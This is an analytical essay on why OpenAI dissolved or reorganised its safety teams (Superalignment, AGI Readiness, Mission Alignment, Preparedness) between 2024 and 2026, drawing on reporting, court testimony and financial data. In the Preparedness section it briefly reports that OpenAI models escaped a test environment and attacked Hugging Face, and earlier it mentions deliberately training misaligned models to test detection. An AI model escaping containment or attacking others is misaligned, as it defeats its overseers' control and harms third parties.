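Outsiders can't tell from Meta's remark about clashing work styles what the disagreement was about. There is far more evidence on the two teams OpenAI dissolved in 2024. One of Superalignment's heads published his complaints the week he left, half a dozen people described the team's troubles to a reporter, and a former member of AGI Readiness later testified in court.

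Internal conflict tends to show in three ways: the team's leaders leave before the company dissolves the team, the company refuses resources the team requested, and the two sides disagree on the record. Each sign can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Why it suggests a conflict | What else could explain it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders leave before the team ends | A head who agreed with the company's plans would probably stay to carry them out | A better job elsewhere, or early knowledge of a plan to close the team | When executives made the decision, and what the head did next |
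| The company refuses resources | Executives rank the team's work below other uses | Every team was short | Whether other teams got what they asked for |
| The parties disagree on record | Both sides treat the matter as a dispute | The closure itself caused the grievance | Whether the complaint is older than the closure |

### What 20% of the compute could mean

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), existing alignment methods relied on people to judge a model's behaviour and would fail once models became much smarter than their judges. The company wanted to solve this problem within four years.

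The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that research. To check the system, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for its causes inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. All of this takes a lot of compute, which mattered as much to the team as staff did.

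OpenAI promised the Superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. The promise covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not chips it obtained later. The company never told the team how it would spread the 20% over the four years, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*.

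A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and its capacity doubled every year after that. Each percentage in the table is a share of OpenAI's capacity for the year shown.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 | 100% |
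| Pledge means 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 | 5.3% |
| Pledge means 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 | 1.3% |
| Pledge means 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading of the pledge, alignment research would get about 5% of OpenAI's compute over the four years. If capacity tripled each year instead of doubling, the total would be 4,000 units, and the pledge would be 0.5% to 2% of it.

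OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Commentators often missed this. For example, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) described the pledge as a promise of 20% of the company's computing resources to the team.

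Kahn's sources all agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, OpenAI broke it. If it meant 20 units in all, spread evenly, only about 4 were due when the team ended ten months later. On the last reading in the table, less than 1 was due. OpenAI could also argue that it can still keep the promise through other teams, since the four years run until July 2027. The loose wording makes a breach hard to prove, but a company that meant to give the team a fixed share would surely have told the team what that share was.

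### Refused requests

The requests that OpenAI turned down are better evidence of conflict than the pledge. OpenAI reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely rejected Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

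In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. But one source said a shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

About six people familiar with the team's work spoke to Kahn, all anonymously. They may have sympathized with the team, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to him. But the sources were taking a risk, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back shares that former employees had already earned if they criticized it. The sources may have been angry, but they are unlikely to have invented a story lightly. Leike also complained publicly about compute under his own name.

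The biggest gap in this evidence is that nobody has reported whether OpenAI also turned down flex requests from its other research groups. The refusals would be strong evidence that executives thought less of Superalignment's work if the other groups usually got their chips, but not if every group was turned down.

### The board crisis

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after November 2023. That month, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and he was back within days. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He lost his board seat and never returned to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until May 2024.

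The board's quarrel with Altman was mainly about trust, so it would be too simple to call it a fight between safety and profit. Safety was one of the subjects on which some directors felt they could not rely on him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified in 2026 that the board was worried mainly about his leadership and his relationships with investors, rather than the safety of ChatGPT, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Another director, Tasha McCauley, accused him of fostering a culture of lying and said he had misled others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, Altman told the court that there had been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" but denied trying to deceive it.

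The crisis could have hurt Superalignment even if nobody wanted to punish the team. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on it with enough influence to win arguments over compute. According to some reports, he was still leading the team remotely that winter, but the sources denied this. A team that has to renegotiate its budget every quarter will probably get less after losing its most powerful advocate.

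This explanation also fits Murati's behaviour better than revenge does. She was involved in the refusals, but she did not support Altman unquestioningly. She later testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026)).

Kahn's sixth source disagreed with the other five about the timing and said the team had lacked compute from the start. If so, the board crisis at most worsened an existing problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher who later said that people focused on AGI safety were losing influence at OpenAI, also dated his doubts to before the crisis. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had already considered leaving by then.

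### Who moved first in May 2024

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. He added that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. According to Kahn, the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

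The events in that order fit the first sign of conflict well. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it had started to integrate the team's work into its research groups "weeks ago". If so, the heads may have resigned because they knew the team was ending. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the closure look planned, since otherwise its safety team would have seemed to collapse in a week. Still, both accounts may be accurate, because executives can start merging a team into others long before they tell its members.

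The complaints about compute predate the closure in both accounts, so there was a conflict either way. How much of the closure to attribute to that conflict depends on whether OpenAI decided to merge the team before the resignations. If it did, the resignations sped up a strategic reorganization; if not, they caused the closure, or at least gave executives an opportunity for it.

Altman replied on X that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer post on behalf of himself and Altman, saying that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". In the passages that Axios and Kahn quoted, neither man disputed what Leike had said about compute.

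Kahn interpreted the longer post as a preference for testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. The word "theoretical" is a little unfair to Superalignment, which had planned from the start to run experiments on existing models. The disagreement over research priorities was about which models the research was for. Leike wanted much more effort on controlling systems that did not exist yet, while Altman and Brockman stressed the next product. The disagreement ended with the two heads of the team leaving the company.

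### Could the team have become unnecessary?

Salib, a law professor, considers some less troubling explanations. OpenAI might have found out how to make advanced AI safe, or realized that it would never build anything dangerous. In either case, Superalignment would have been obsolete and its heads, Leike and Sutskever, would have been trying to stay relevant. Salib rejects this because both men could easily have moved to well-paid jobs making models more capable. Leike helped invent the training method that made language models useful as chatbots, and Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. Both also kept working on safety after they left, which supports Salib's argument. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic to work on alignment.

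Salib also considers the possibility that OpenAI's leaders honestly changed their minds and came to think the risk smaller than they had believed in 2023. Some prominent researchers would agree with them, and Goldman lists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who think fears about AGI are exaggerated. Salib answers that ten months is far too short a time to drop a precaution against a danger the company itself had described as a possible cause of human extinction. That is a good criticism of the decision, but it does not rule out a change of mind.

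He concludes that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were all deluded, but some may have left for other reasons. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive and lost, which would have made it hard for him to stay whatever OpenAI thought about safety, so his departure is weak evidence about the company's priorities. Leike's departure is much stronger evidence, because the reasons he gave concerned the work.

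Internal conflict is the best explanation for the end of Superalignment, but strategy also played a part. OpenAI could have appointed new heads and kept the other 25 people together. Instead, it spread them among other groups, as Microsoft had done with most of its ethics and society team. If the team had had enough compute and Sutskever had still been at work, it would probably have lasted beyond May 2024. If the two heads had left for unrelated reasons, a company that valued the team more would probably have replaced them.

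### How many safety researchers left

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. That is a loss of about 47%, although some later accounts put it at "more than half". Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he must have relied on friends at the company for part of this count.

Reporters named almost as many departures as Kokotajlo counted. Goldman lists eight researchers who left after Sutskever and Leike, including another co-founder, John Schulman. Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself bring the number to 11, and Salib adds Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on governance. If Kokotajlo counted all 12 among the 30, they account for all but two of the 14 departures. It is less clear how he arrived at 30, because Superalignment alone still had about 25 members in May. He may have left out people whose work he considered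 less relevant to AGI.

Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's total staff grew from about 770 to 1,700, so by Kokotajlo's count the share working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to about 1%. OpenAI was hiring quickly while this group shrank, whereas a company in financial stress cuts staff across the board.

Kokotajlo thought the researchers had left independently, as people "individually giving up", but said he could not speak for all of their reasons. Some may have had better offers, since every AI company wanted people with their skills. He acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

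At the 2026 trial, Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, gave a much larger number. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, KTVU reported. He included the staff who build guardrails for current products, write the rules for models' behaviour and investigate misuse. Kokotajlo had counted only people working on the long-term risks of AGI, almost two years earlier. Both figures could be right, but they count different groups, so the difference between them doesn't show how OpenAI's safety staffing changed.

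### AGI Readiness and Miles Brundage

AGI Readiness had a very different job from Superalignment. It advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready for AGI. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, defined readiness roughly as being prepared to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and in ways that benefit people. Rosie Campbell, a team member, said the team worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of AI's power, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This work requires researchers and access to executives, but very little compute.

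In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He thought he would have more impact outside the industry, where he could publish freely and be more independent. He wanted to work on problems that affected all AI companies, and he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they should do. He accepted that a company has to limit what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules on this, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

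He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He described the company as an exciting place to work and said it had offered to support his research.

The signs of conflict are much weaker for AGI Readiness than for Superalignment. Brundage announced his resignation and the end of the team in the same message, so it is unclear which came first. The team had begun to break up shortly before, when its economic research group became separate. No one has reported that OpenAI refused the team money or staff. The limits on publishing come closest to a refused resource, because policy researchers who cannot publish lose most of their influence outside the company.

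Brundage has some support on that point from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman two months before Brundage left that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was suitable to publish. Both men had worked on policy at OpenAI and may have influenced each other's views, but Brundage was much friendlier to the company and had less reason to exaggerate.

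Some observers suspected that Brundage was being diplomatic. He may have wanted OpenAI to keep hiring cautious people and avoided frightening them away, and he may have found that the executives he had "already told" what to do were not listening. His farewell message hinted at this when he urged his colleagues to speak up and warned that OpenAI would make bad decisions if they gave in to groupthink. But after giving the same advice for years, he may simply have felt that he had finished the job. He was also one of the first employees to sign the letter asking for Altman's return in 2023. It seems best to take his stated reasons as true, though perhaps incomplete.

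OpenAI dispersed the team. The economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The other members were to join various groups, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Josh Achiam was setting up. Campbell looked for another job at OpenAI but found none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

OpenAI therefore most likely ended AGI Readiness as part of a strategic reorganization after a voluntary resignation, though there was also a mild conflict over publishing. The team depended heavily on one well-known adviser, and OpenAI may have seen little point in keeping it without him. But if OpenAI had badly wanted such advice, it could have hired someone else to lead the team.

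### Campbell's testimony

Elon Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify in Musk v. OpenAI in May 2026. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Campbell said that during her years at the company it had shifted its focus from research towards products, and that both long-term safety teams had disappeared. Without that kind of work, she said, it "would be difficult to achieve the mission". She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than the ones they replaced.

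In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She acknowledged that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint that a lack of compute was holding up Superalignment's crucial safety research. If he was right, at least part of the mission needed a great deal of compute, and someone had to pay for it. Campbell's answer makes more sense for her own team, which mostly needed time to think and permission to publish.

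Other parts of her testimony also helped OpenAI. She said Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety. She had also supported Altman's return in 2023, though only because she understood it to be the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart and its staff from moving to Microsoft.

Axios and Kahn both reported the end of Superalignment as it happened in May 2024, and Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness that October. The Mendocino Voice's later report of the trial said Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve AGI Readiness and "would also" disband Superalignment. The 2024 records are more reliable than this summary of what a witness remembered a year and a half later. The trial report makes it look as if OpenAI removed all its long-term safety staff at once, just after taking billions from new investors, but Superalignment ended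 more than four months before that money arrived.

Sworn testimony carries more weight than an anonymous remark, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can cross-examine the witness. But each side picks its witnesses. Musk's lawyers needed people who thought OpenAI had neglected safety, and OpenAI's lawyers called Kolter, who said it was not his experience that the company put profit first. Kolter joined the board three months after Superalignment ended, so he did not see how executives had treated the team.

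The verdict does not help decide between them. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

### Losing $5 billion a year with money to spare

OpenAI was losing far more money in 2024 than Twitter had been when Musk bought it. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and a loss of about $5 billion. That implies costs of about $8.7 billion, or about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Yet in early October investors gave it $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and banks offered it a $4 billion credit line.

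| | Twitter, November 2022 | OpenAI, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss | $1.3–3 billion in cash, on estimates for the following year | About $5 billion |
| Revenue | Falling | Growing fast |
| Debt | About $13 billion, costing roughly $1 billion a year in interest | Small by comparison |
| New money | The owner chose not to put in more | $6.6 billion from investors and $4 billion of credit |
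| Staff | Cut by about half | More than doubled in a year |

Investors will fund losses if they expect large profits later. At that valuation, the $6.6 billion bought them about 4% of the company, and OpenAI could cover a year's loss by selling about 3% of itself. Suppose an investor thought OpenAI had a one-in-four chance of some day being worth $1 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value would be $250 billion, well above that valuation, though the investor would have to wait years for the outcome. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU, partly because later investors had put in more money.

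OpenAI also had more control over its losses than Twitter did. Twitter owed interest however its business performed. OpenAI was spending heavily on training new models and on growth, and could have cut that spending if its investors had lost patience. At a loss of $5 billion a year, the new $6.6 billion would have lasted about 16 months, or about 25 months with the credit line. That isn't long, but it is ample for a company that can expect to raise money again.

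Less is public about OpenAI's cash in May 2024, when Superalignment ended. The company relied largely on money from Microsoft, which invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. It was also hiring, and it presented a new model, GPT-4o, the same week Sutskever and Leike left. It seems OpenAI could still pay for 25 researchers.

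Investors in the October round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its corporate form within two years. OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can seek profit but must also consider a stated public purpose. It completed the change in 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. At the trial, Altman defended commercial fundraising by saying that the more the for-profit arm could raise, the more the nonprofit would benefit, KTVU reported.

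A company with such investors can be rich and still be under pressure to favour products over long-term research. This could have affected AGI Readiness, which ended about three weeks after the October round. But there is no sign that investors asked for the team's removal or knew much about it. Brundage did not mention the round as a reason for leaving. He was worried at first when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, but later came to accept it.

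### A shortage of money or a choice between uses

OpenAI's refusal to give the Superalignment team compute can look like the result of a shortage of money, because compute was the company's largest expense. Superalignment's compute was expensive, unlike the last seven members of Microsoft's ethics and society team, whose cost was trivial. If half of OpenAI's $8.7 billion of costs in 2024 went on compute, 5% of that compute would have cost about $220 million and 20% about $870 million. The salaries of 25 researchers, even at $1 million each, would have come to only $25 million. Moving the researchers to other teams saved no salaries, but denying them compute freed an expensive resource.

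OpenAI's compute was growing, and its executives decided which projects would get it. When they refused requests for compute, they were choosing to use it on other projects, not reducing the company's spending. A company in financial stress would have cut its compute in general, renting fewer chips and delaying new models.

Even a company with unlimited money has to ration chips when it cannot get them fast enough. A chip running an alignment experiment cannot serve ChatGPT users or train the next model at the same time. Executives who turn down a request for chips are judging that using them elsewhere will do more good or earn more money.

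Altman and his colleagues could have made that judgment without any contempt for safety. Products brought in revenue and investment, which paid for more chips, some of which could later go to safety research. On this view, a small share of a much larger supply may be worth more to alignment researchers than a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023. However, the same argument would justify waiting again next year. It would be convincing if safety teams' compute had grown along with the company's, but five of Kahn's six sources said that Superalignment's access had become worse.

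## Weighing disputed accounts: OpenAI's reorganizations in 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams ended in 2024, and the only dispute is over why. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, but OpenAI denied it. The company had already reorganized its safety staff twice that year, dispersing a small team called Mission Alignment by February and putting its safety and research teams under one executive in July.

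When a company and unnamed sources contradict each other, it is usually better to assess each claim separately than to accept one side's whole story, because the two sides often agree on most of the claims. Suppose someone writes that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness to save money before selling shares to the public. That sentence makes at least three claims: that the team no longer exists, that ending it saved money, and that the share sale was the reason. Any one of them could be true and the others false.

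A claim that both sides make is fairly reliable, especially if it embarrasses one of them. If one side makes a claim and the other doesn't address it, that is weak evidence for the claim, since a company that answers a story in detail would probably deny the parts it knew to be wrong. If one side denies a claim, readers need to check who was in a position to know and whether both sides mean the same thing by their words. Reports also need to be traced to their source. All the coverage of Google's 2026 move, for example, came from one newspaper article.

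An anonymous source told Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, that people saw the departure of several top executives in 2026 as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. That remark helps the company, and it deserves as much caution as an anonymous complaint.

### Mission Alignment

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in the company. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". On 11 February, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the reassignments. Platformer's columnist discloses having a boyfriend at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. That would be a reason to treat the column's opinions with some care, but OpenAI's confirmation settles that the staff were reassigned.

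Journalists disagree more about what the team did. Ropek quotes OpenAI describing the work as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That sounds like technical research, and Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* treats the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment. According to Platformer, OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On that account, the "alignment" in the team's name was between the company and its mission, rather than between an AI model and its users.

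Platformer's description fits the other evidence better. Sam Altman announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024, four months after OpenAI had dispersed Superalignment. The following month Mission Alignment took over some projects from AGI Readiness, which had worked on policy. In July 2026 OpenAI also had a separate head of alignment, Mia Glaese. The company's own description deserves some weight, and some of the seven may have done technical work, but the seven were not the company's alignment researchers.

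CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* makes a different mistake, listing Mission Alignment among the predecessors of Preparedness. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had already taken over Preparedness in July 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, about two months before Mission Alignment existed. Mistakes like these make separate teams look like one safety team that OpenAI keeps closing.

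OpenAI dispersed the Mission Alignment team, most likely as part of a strategic reorganization, though there is little evidence about the motive. Achiam's new title could have been a promotion or a polite way to take a team away from him. He resigned in early July, about five months later. A sidelined employee might leave then, but so might one with a better offer, so his resignation alone is weak evidence of a conflict.

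### The merger of safety and research

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving, WIRED reported. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had written to staff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her.

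Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run Safety Systems since 2024, according to Stan. His work covered model alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities that Preparedness relied on. It is unclear whether he left because of the merger.

The July merger was a change of reporting line and does not belong on a list of dissolutions. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* names Jain as Heidecke's interim successor, although its subheading gives the impression that Glaese's new post replaced Heidecke's. Stan adds that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor. Safety Systems also still appears as a department in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, a job advertisement online in September.

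The reorganization could still have weakened the safety staff. One executive is now responsible both for improving the models and for deciding whether they are safe, and those aims can conflict. But an executive who runs research can order early changes to a model, while the head of a separate safety department may only be able to request them. Engadget reported that Chen told WIRED safety staff would get an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

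Chen's justification is weak evidence of his motives, because companies give similar justifications for opposite decisions. Google gave much the same one a few weeks later for moving a responsibility team away from its model builders. Stan notes that OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

The pressure Chen described in his memo is more informative. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster than before and that release cycles were much shorter. David Robinson, who wrote the launch safety reports, described the same pace when he left that autumn. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", The News International reported. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule and thought AI laboratories needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI said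 it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Chen, a research chief, and Robinson, a departing critic, drew different conclusions, but both said that OpenAI was releasing models very quickly. Their agreement makes the fast pace about as well established as anything about the company's internal affairs can be. It also makes strategic reorganization the best explanation for the merger, since a company that releases models more often has a practical reason to involve safety staff earlier.

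### Does Preparedness still exist?

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI shut down Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The news drew particular attention because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

In a reply published on 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) printed the same statement and apologized for its first version of the story.

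| Claim | Financial Times, as other outlets relay it | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people lead the work on different risks | Yes, for example on biology and cyber | Yes, and on self-improvement too | Agreed |
| Dylan Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness | Yes | Not in the statement, but Engadget "understands" that it is true | Not disputed |
| Staff lost their jobs in the change | Apparently nobody did | Not mentioned | Not disputed |
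| The leaders sit in separate existing teams | Yes | Says only that they all report to Jain | Unclear |
| Preparedness has ended as a team | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Scandinaro's move was the only change | No | Not in the statement, but Engadget "understands" that it is true | Disputed |

The volume of coverage does not strengthen the case that the team has ended, because The Next Web, Engadget and CTech all relied on the Financial Times. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented the team's end as a fact two days before OpenAI's denial appeared. At least four apparent confirmations therefore trace back to a single report. The same caution applies to the denial, which two outlets received in identical words.

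The corrections are also weaker evidence than they look, because neither Engadget nor The Next Web described any new reporting from inside the team. Engadget called its earlier information inaccurate, but it cited only OpenAI's statement and said, without attribution, that it understood Scandinaro's move to be the only change. The Next Web admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing, but it left its original article in place and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

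OpenAI's statement is probably literally true. A company about to sell shares to the public can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so its spokespeople have reason to choose their words carefully. They also have reason to choose the most favourable wording that is true. In the statement, OpenAI does not name a head of Preparedness or say that the three leaders and their staff still work as one group, so "the Preparedness team" may now be a collective name for people in several teams.

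Much of the dispute may therefore be about what "disbanded" means. If a team needs its own head and its own task, Preparedness appears no longer to have its own head. Jain can see all three kinds of risk, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. According to the job advertisement for frontier risk researchers, Preparedness was already part of Safety Systems, so the change seems to have removed a level of management between the head of safety and the specialists.

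### Evidence from job advertisements and earlier vacancies

A team can survive for a while without a head. Candela stepped down from Preparedness in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare project at OpenAI, Obsolete reported. OpenAI later advertised the job and in February 2026 gave it to Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI's denial would be much easier to accept if the company had called the post vacant in August and advertised it again, but its spokesperson described an arrangement in which nobody needs to fill it.

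Scandinaro held the job for about five months. He stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web. His old team, Preparedness, was already responsible for that subject, according to *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, a job advertisement OpenAI had online in June. Self-improvement is also one of the three areas in OpenAI's August statement, so Scandinaro may be one of the leaders who report to Jain. If so, he went from running all of Preparedness to running about a third of it.

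An OpenAI advertisement for researchers still described the Preparedness team's duties on 10 August, after the supposed closure. This slightly favours the company, but recruiters often leave old text online for months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company still applied the team's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, when it assessed its Astra model in September. That does not settle the question either, because a company can keep using a rulebook after closing the team that maintained it.

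OpenAI seems to have split up the team's responsibilities, as the Financial Times reported, but kept the people and the work, as OpenAI said. A dispersal is therefore somewhat more likely than a mere change of leadership. Knowing whether the specialists still share a budget and plan their work together would settle the question, but neither side has made that public, and no clearer account seems to have appeared by early December.

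### Brockman's explanation and the staff's complaints

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards. He said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one person's job changed, because replacing one manager would do little to integrate those areas. He may also have been referring to the July merger, in which case the Preparedness change was probably a later step in the same plan.

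The company also described the changes as "streamlining" before its initial public offering (IPO). Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI had closed Sora, its video-generation app, which had nothing to do with safety.

This push had started months earlier. Dataconomy reported that Altman issued a "code red" memo in December 2025 and that the teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E had limited resources. Chen replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* described projects struggling to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals.

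These reports provide the comparison with other teams that is missing for Superalignment. By early 2026, several teams outside safety had too little compute, and OpenAI was favouring its main product over many other kinds of work. This weakens the case that OpenAI singled out safety, but it does not answer the objection that safety should have been exempt.

Staff told the Financial Times that repeated reshuffles had left them frustrated and burned out. CTech reported that one source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". These complaints are about disorder and lack of attention. Nobody has reported a refused request or a quarrel between Preparedness and the executives. The former head of Preparedness stayed at the company, whereas both heads of Superalignment left.

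Jan Leike, one of those two, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He knows the company well, but he had left more than two years earlier and joined Anthropic. His comment is good evidence about his own experience, but weak evidence about a decision in July 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests other possible motives. Executives may have thought that Preparedness had failed to foresee it, or they may have wanted less scrutiny from the team afterwards. Either motive would fit the timing, but no source has claimed either. In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, so the change had not stopped the company from acting on a safety warning.

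### Losing more than $10 billion a quarter before a share sale

OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12) was about $40 billion in August 2026. CTech reported that it had grown by more than 66% since the end of 2025, which implies about $24 billion then. By the end of November it was about $50 billion but had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

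OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.35 in 2024. But at that rate it would lose almost $44 billion a year, nearly nine times the $5 billion it lost in 2024. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so the comparison is approximate.

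At its May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI could cover a year of such losses by selling about 5% of the company, up from about 3% in 2024. CTech reported that a share sale could value it at around $1 trillion. OpenAI could therefore probably still raise the money it needed, but it depended more on investors' confidence than before. If investors had lost interest, it would have had to cut its spending quickly.

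OpenAI's need for cash does not explain the change to Preparedness, because the change saved almost nothing. OpenAI's advertisement for a researcher on the team offers a salary of up to $445,000, plus shares. If the team had 50 people, all on that top salary, they would cost about $22 million a year before shares, less than OpenAI spent every two and a half hours in the third quarter. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the company did not save even that.

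Companies cut their most expensive work when they need cash, and work that is hard to explain when they want to look orderly to investors. Closing Sora fits both motives, because generating video takes a lot of compute and was not part of the main business. Splitting up Preparedness fits only the wish to look orderly, since fewer separate teams and a shorter chain of command may look tidier to shareholders even if costs stay the same.

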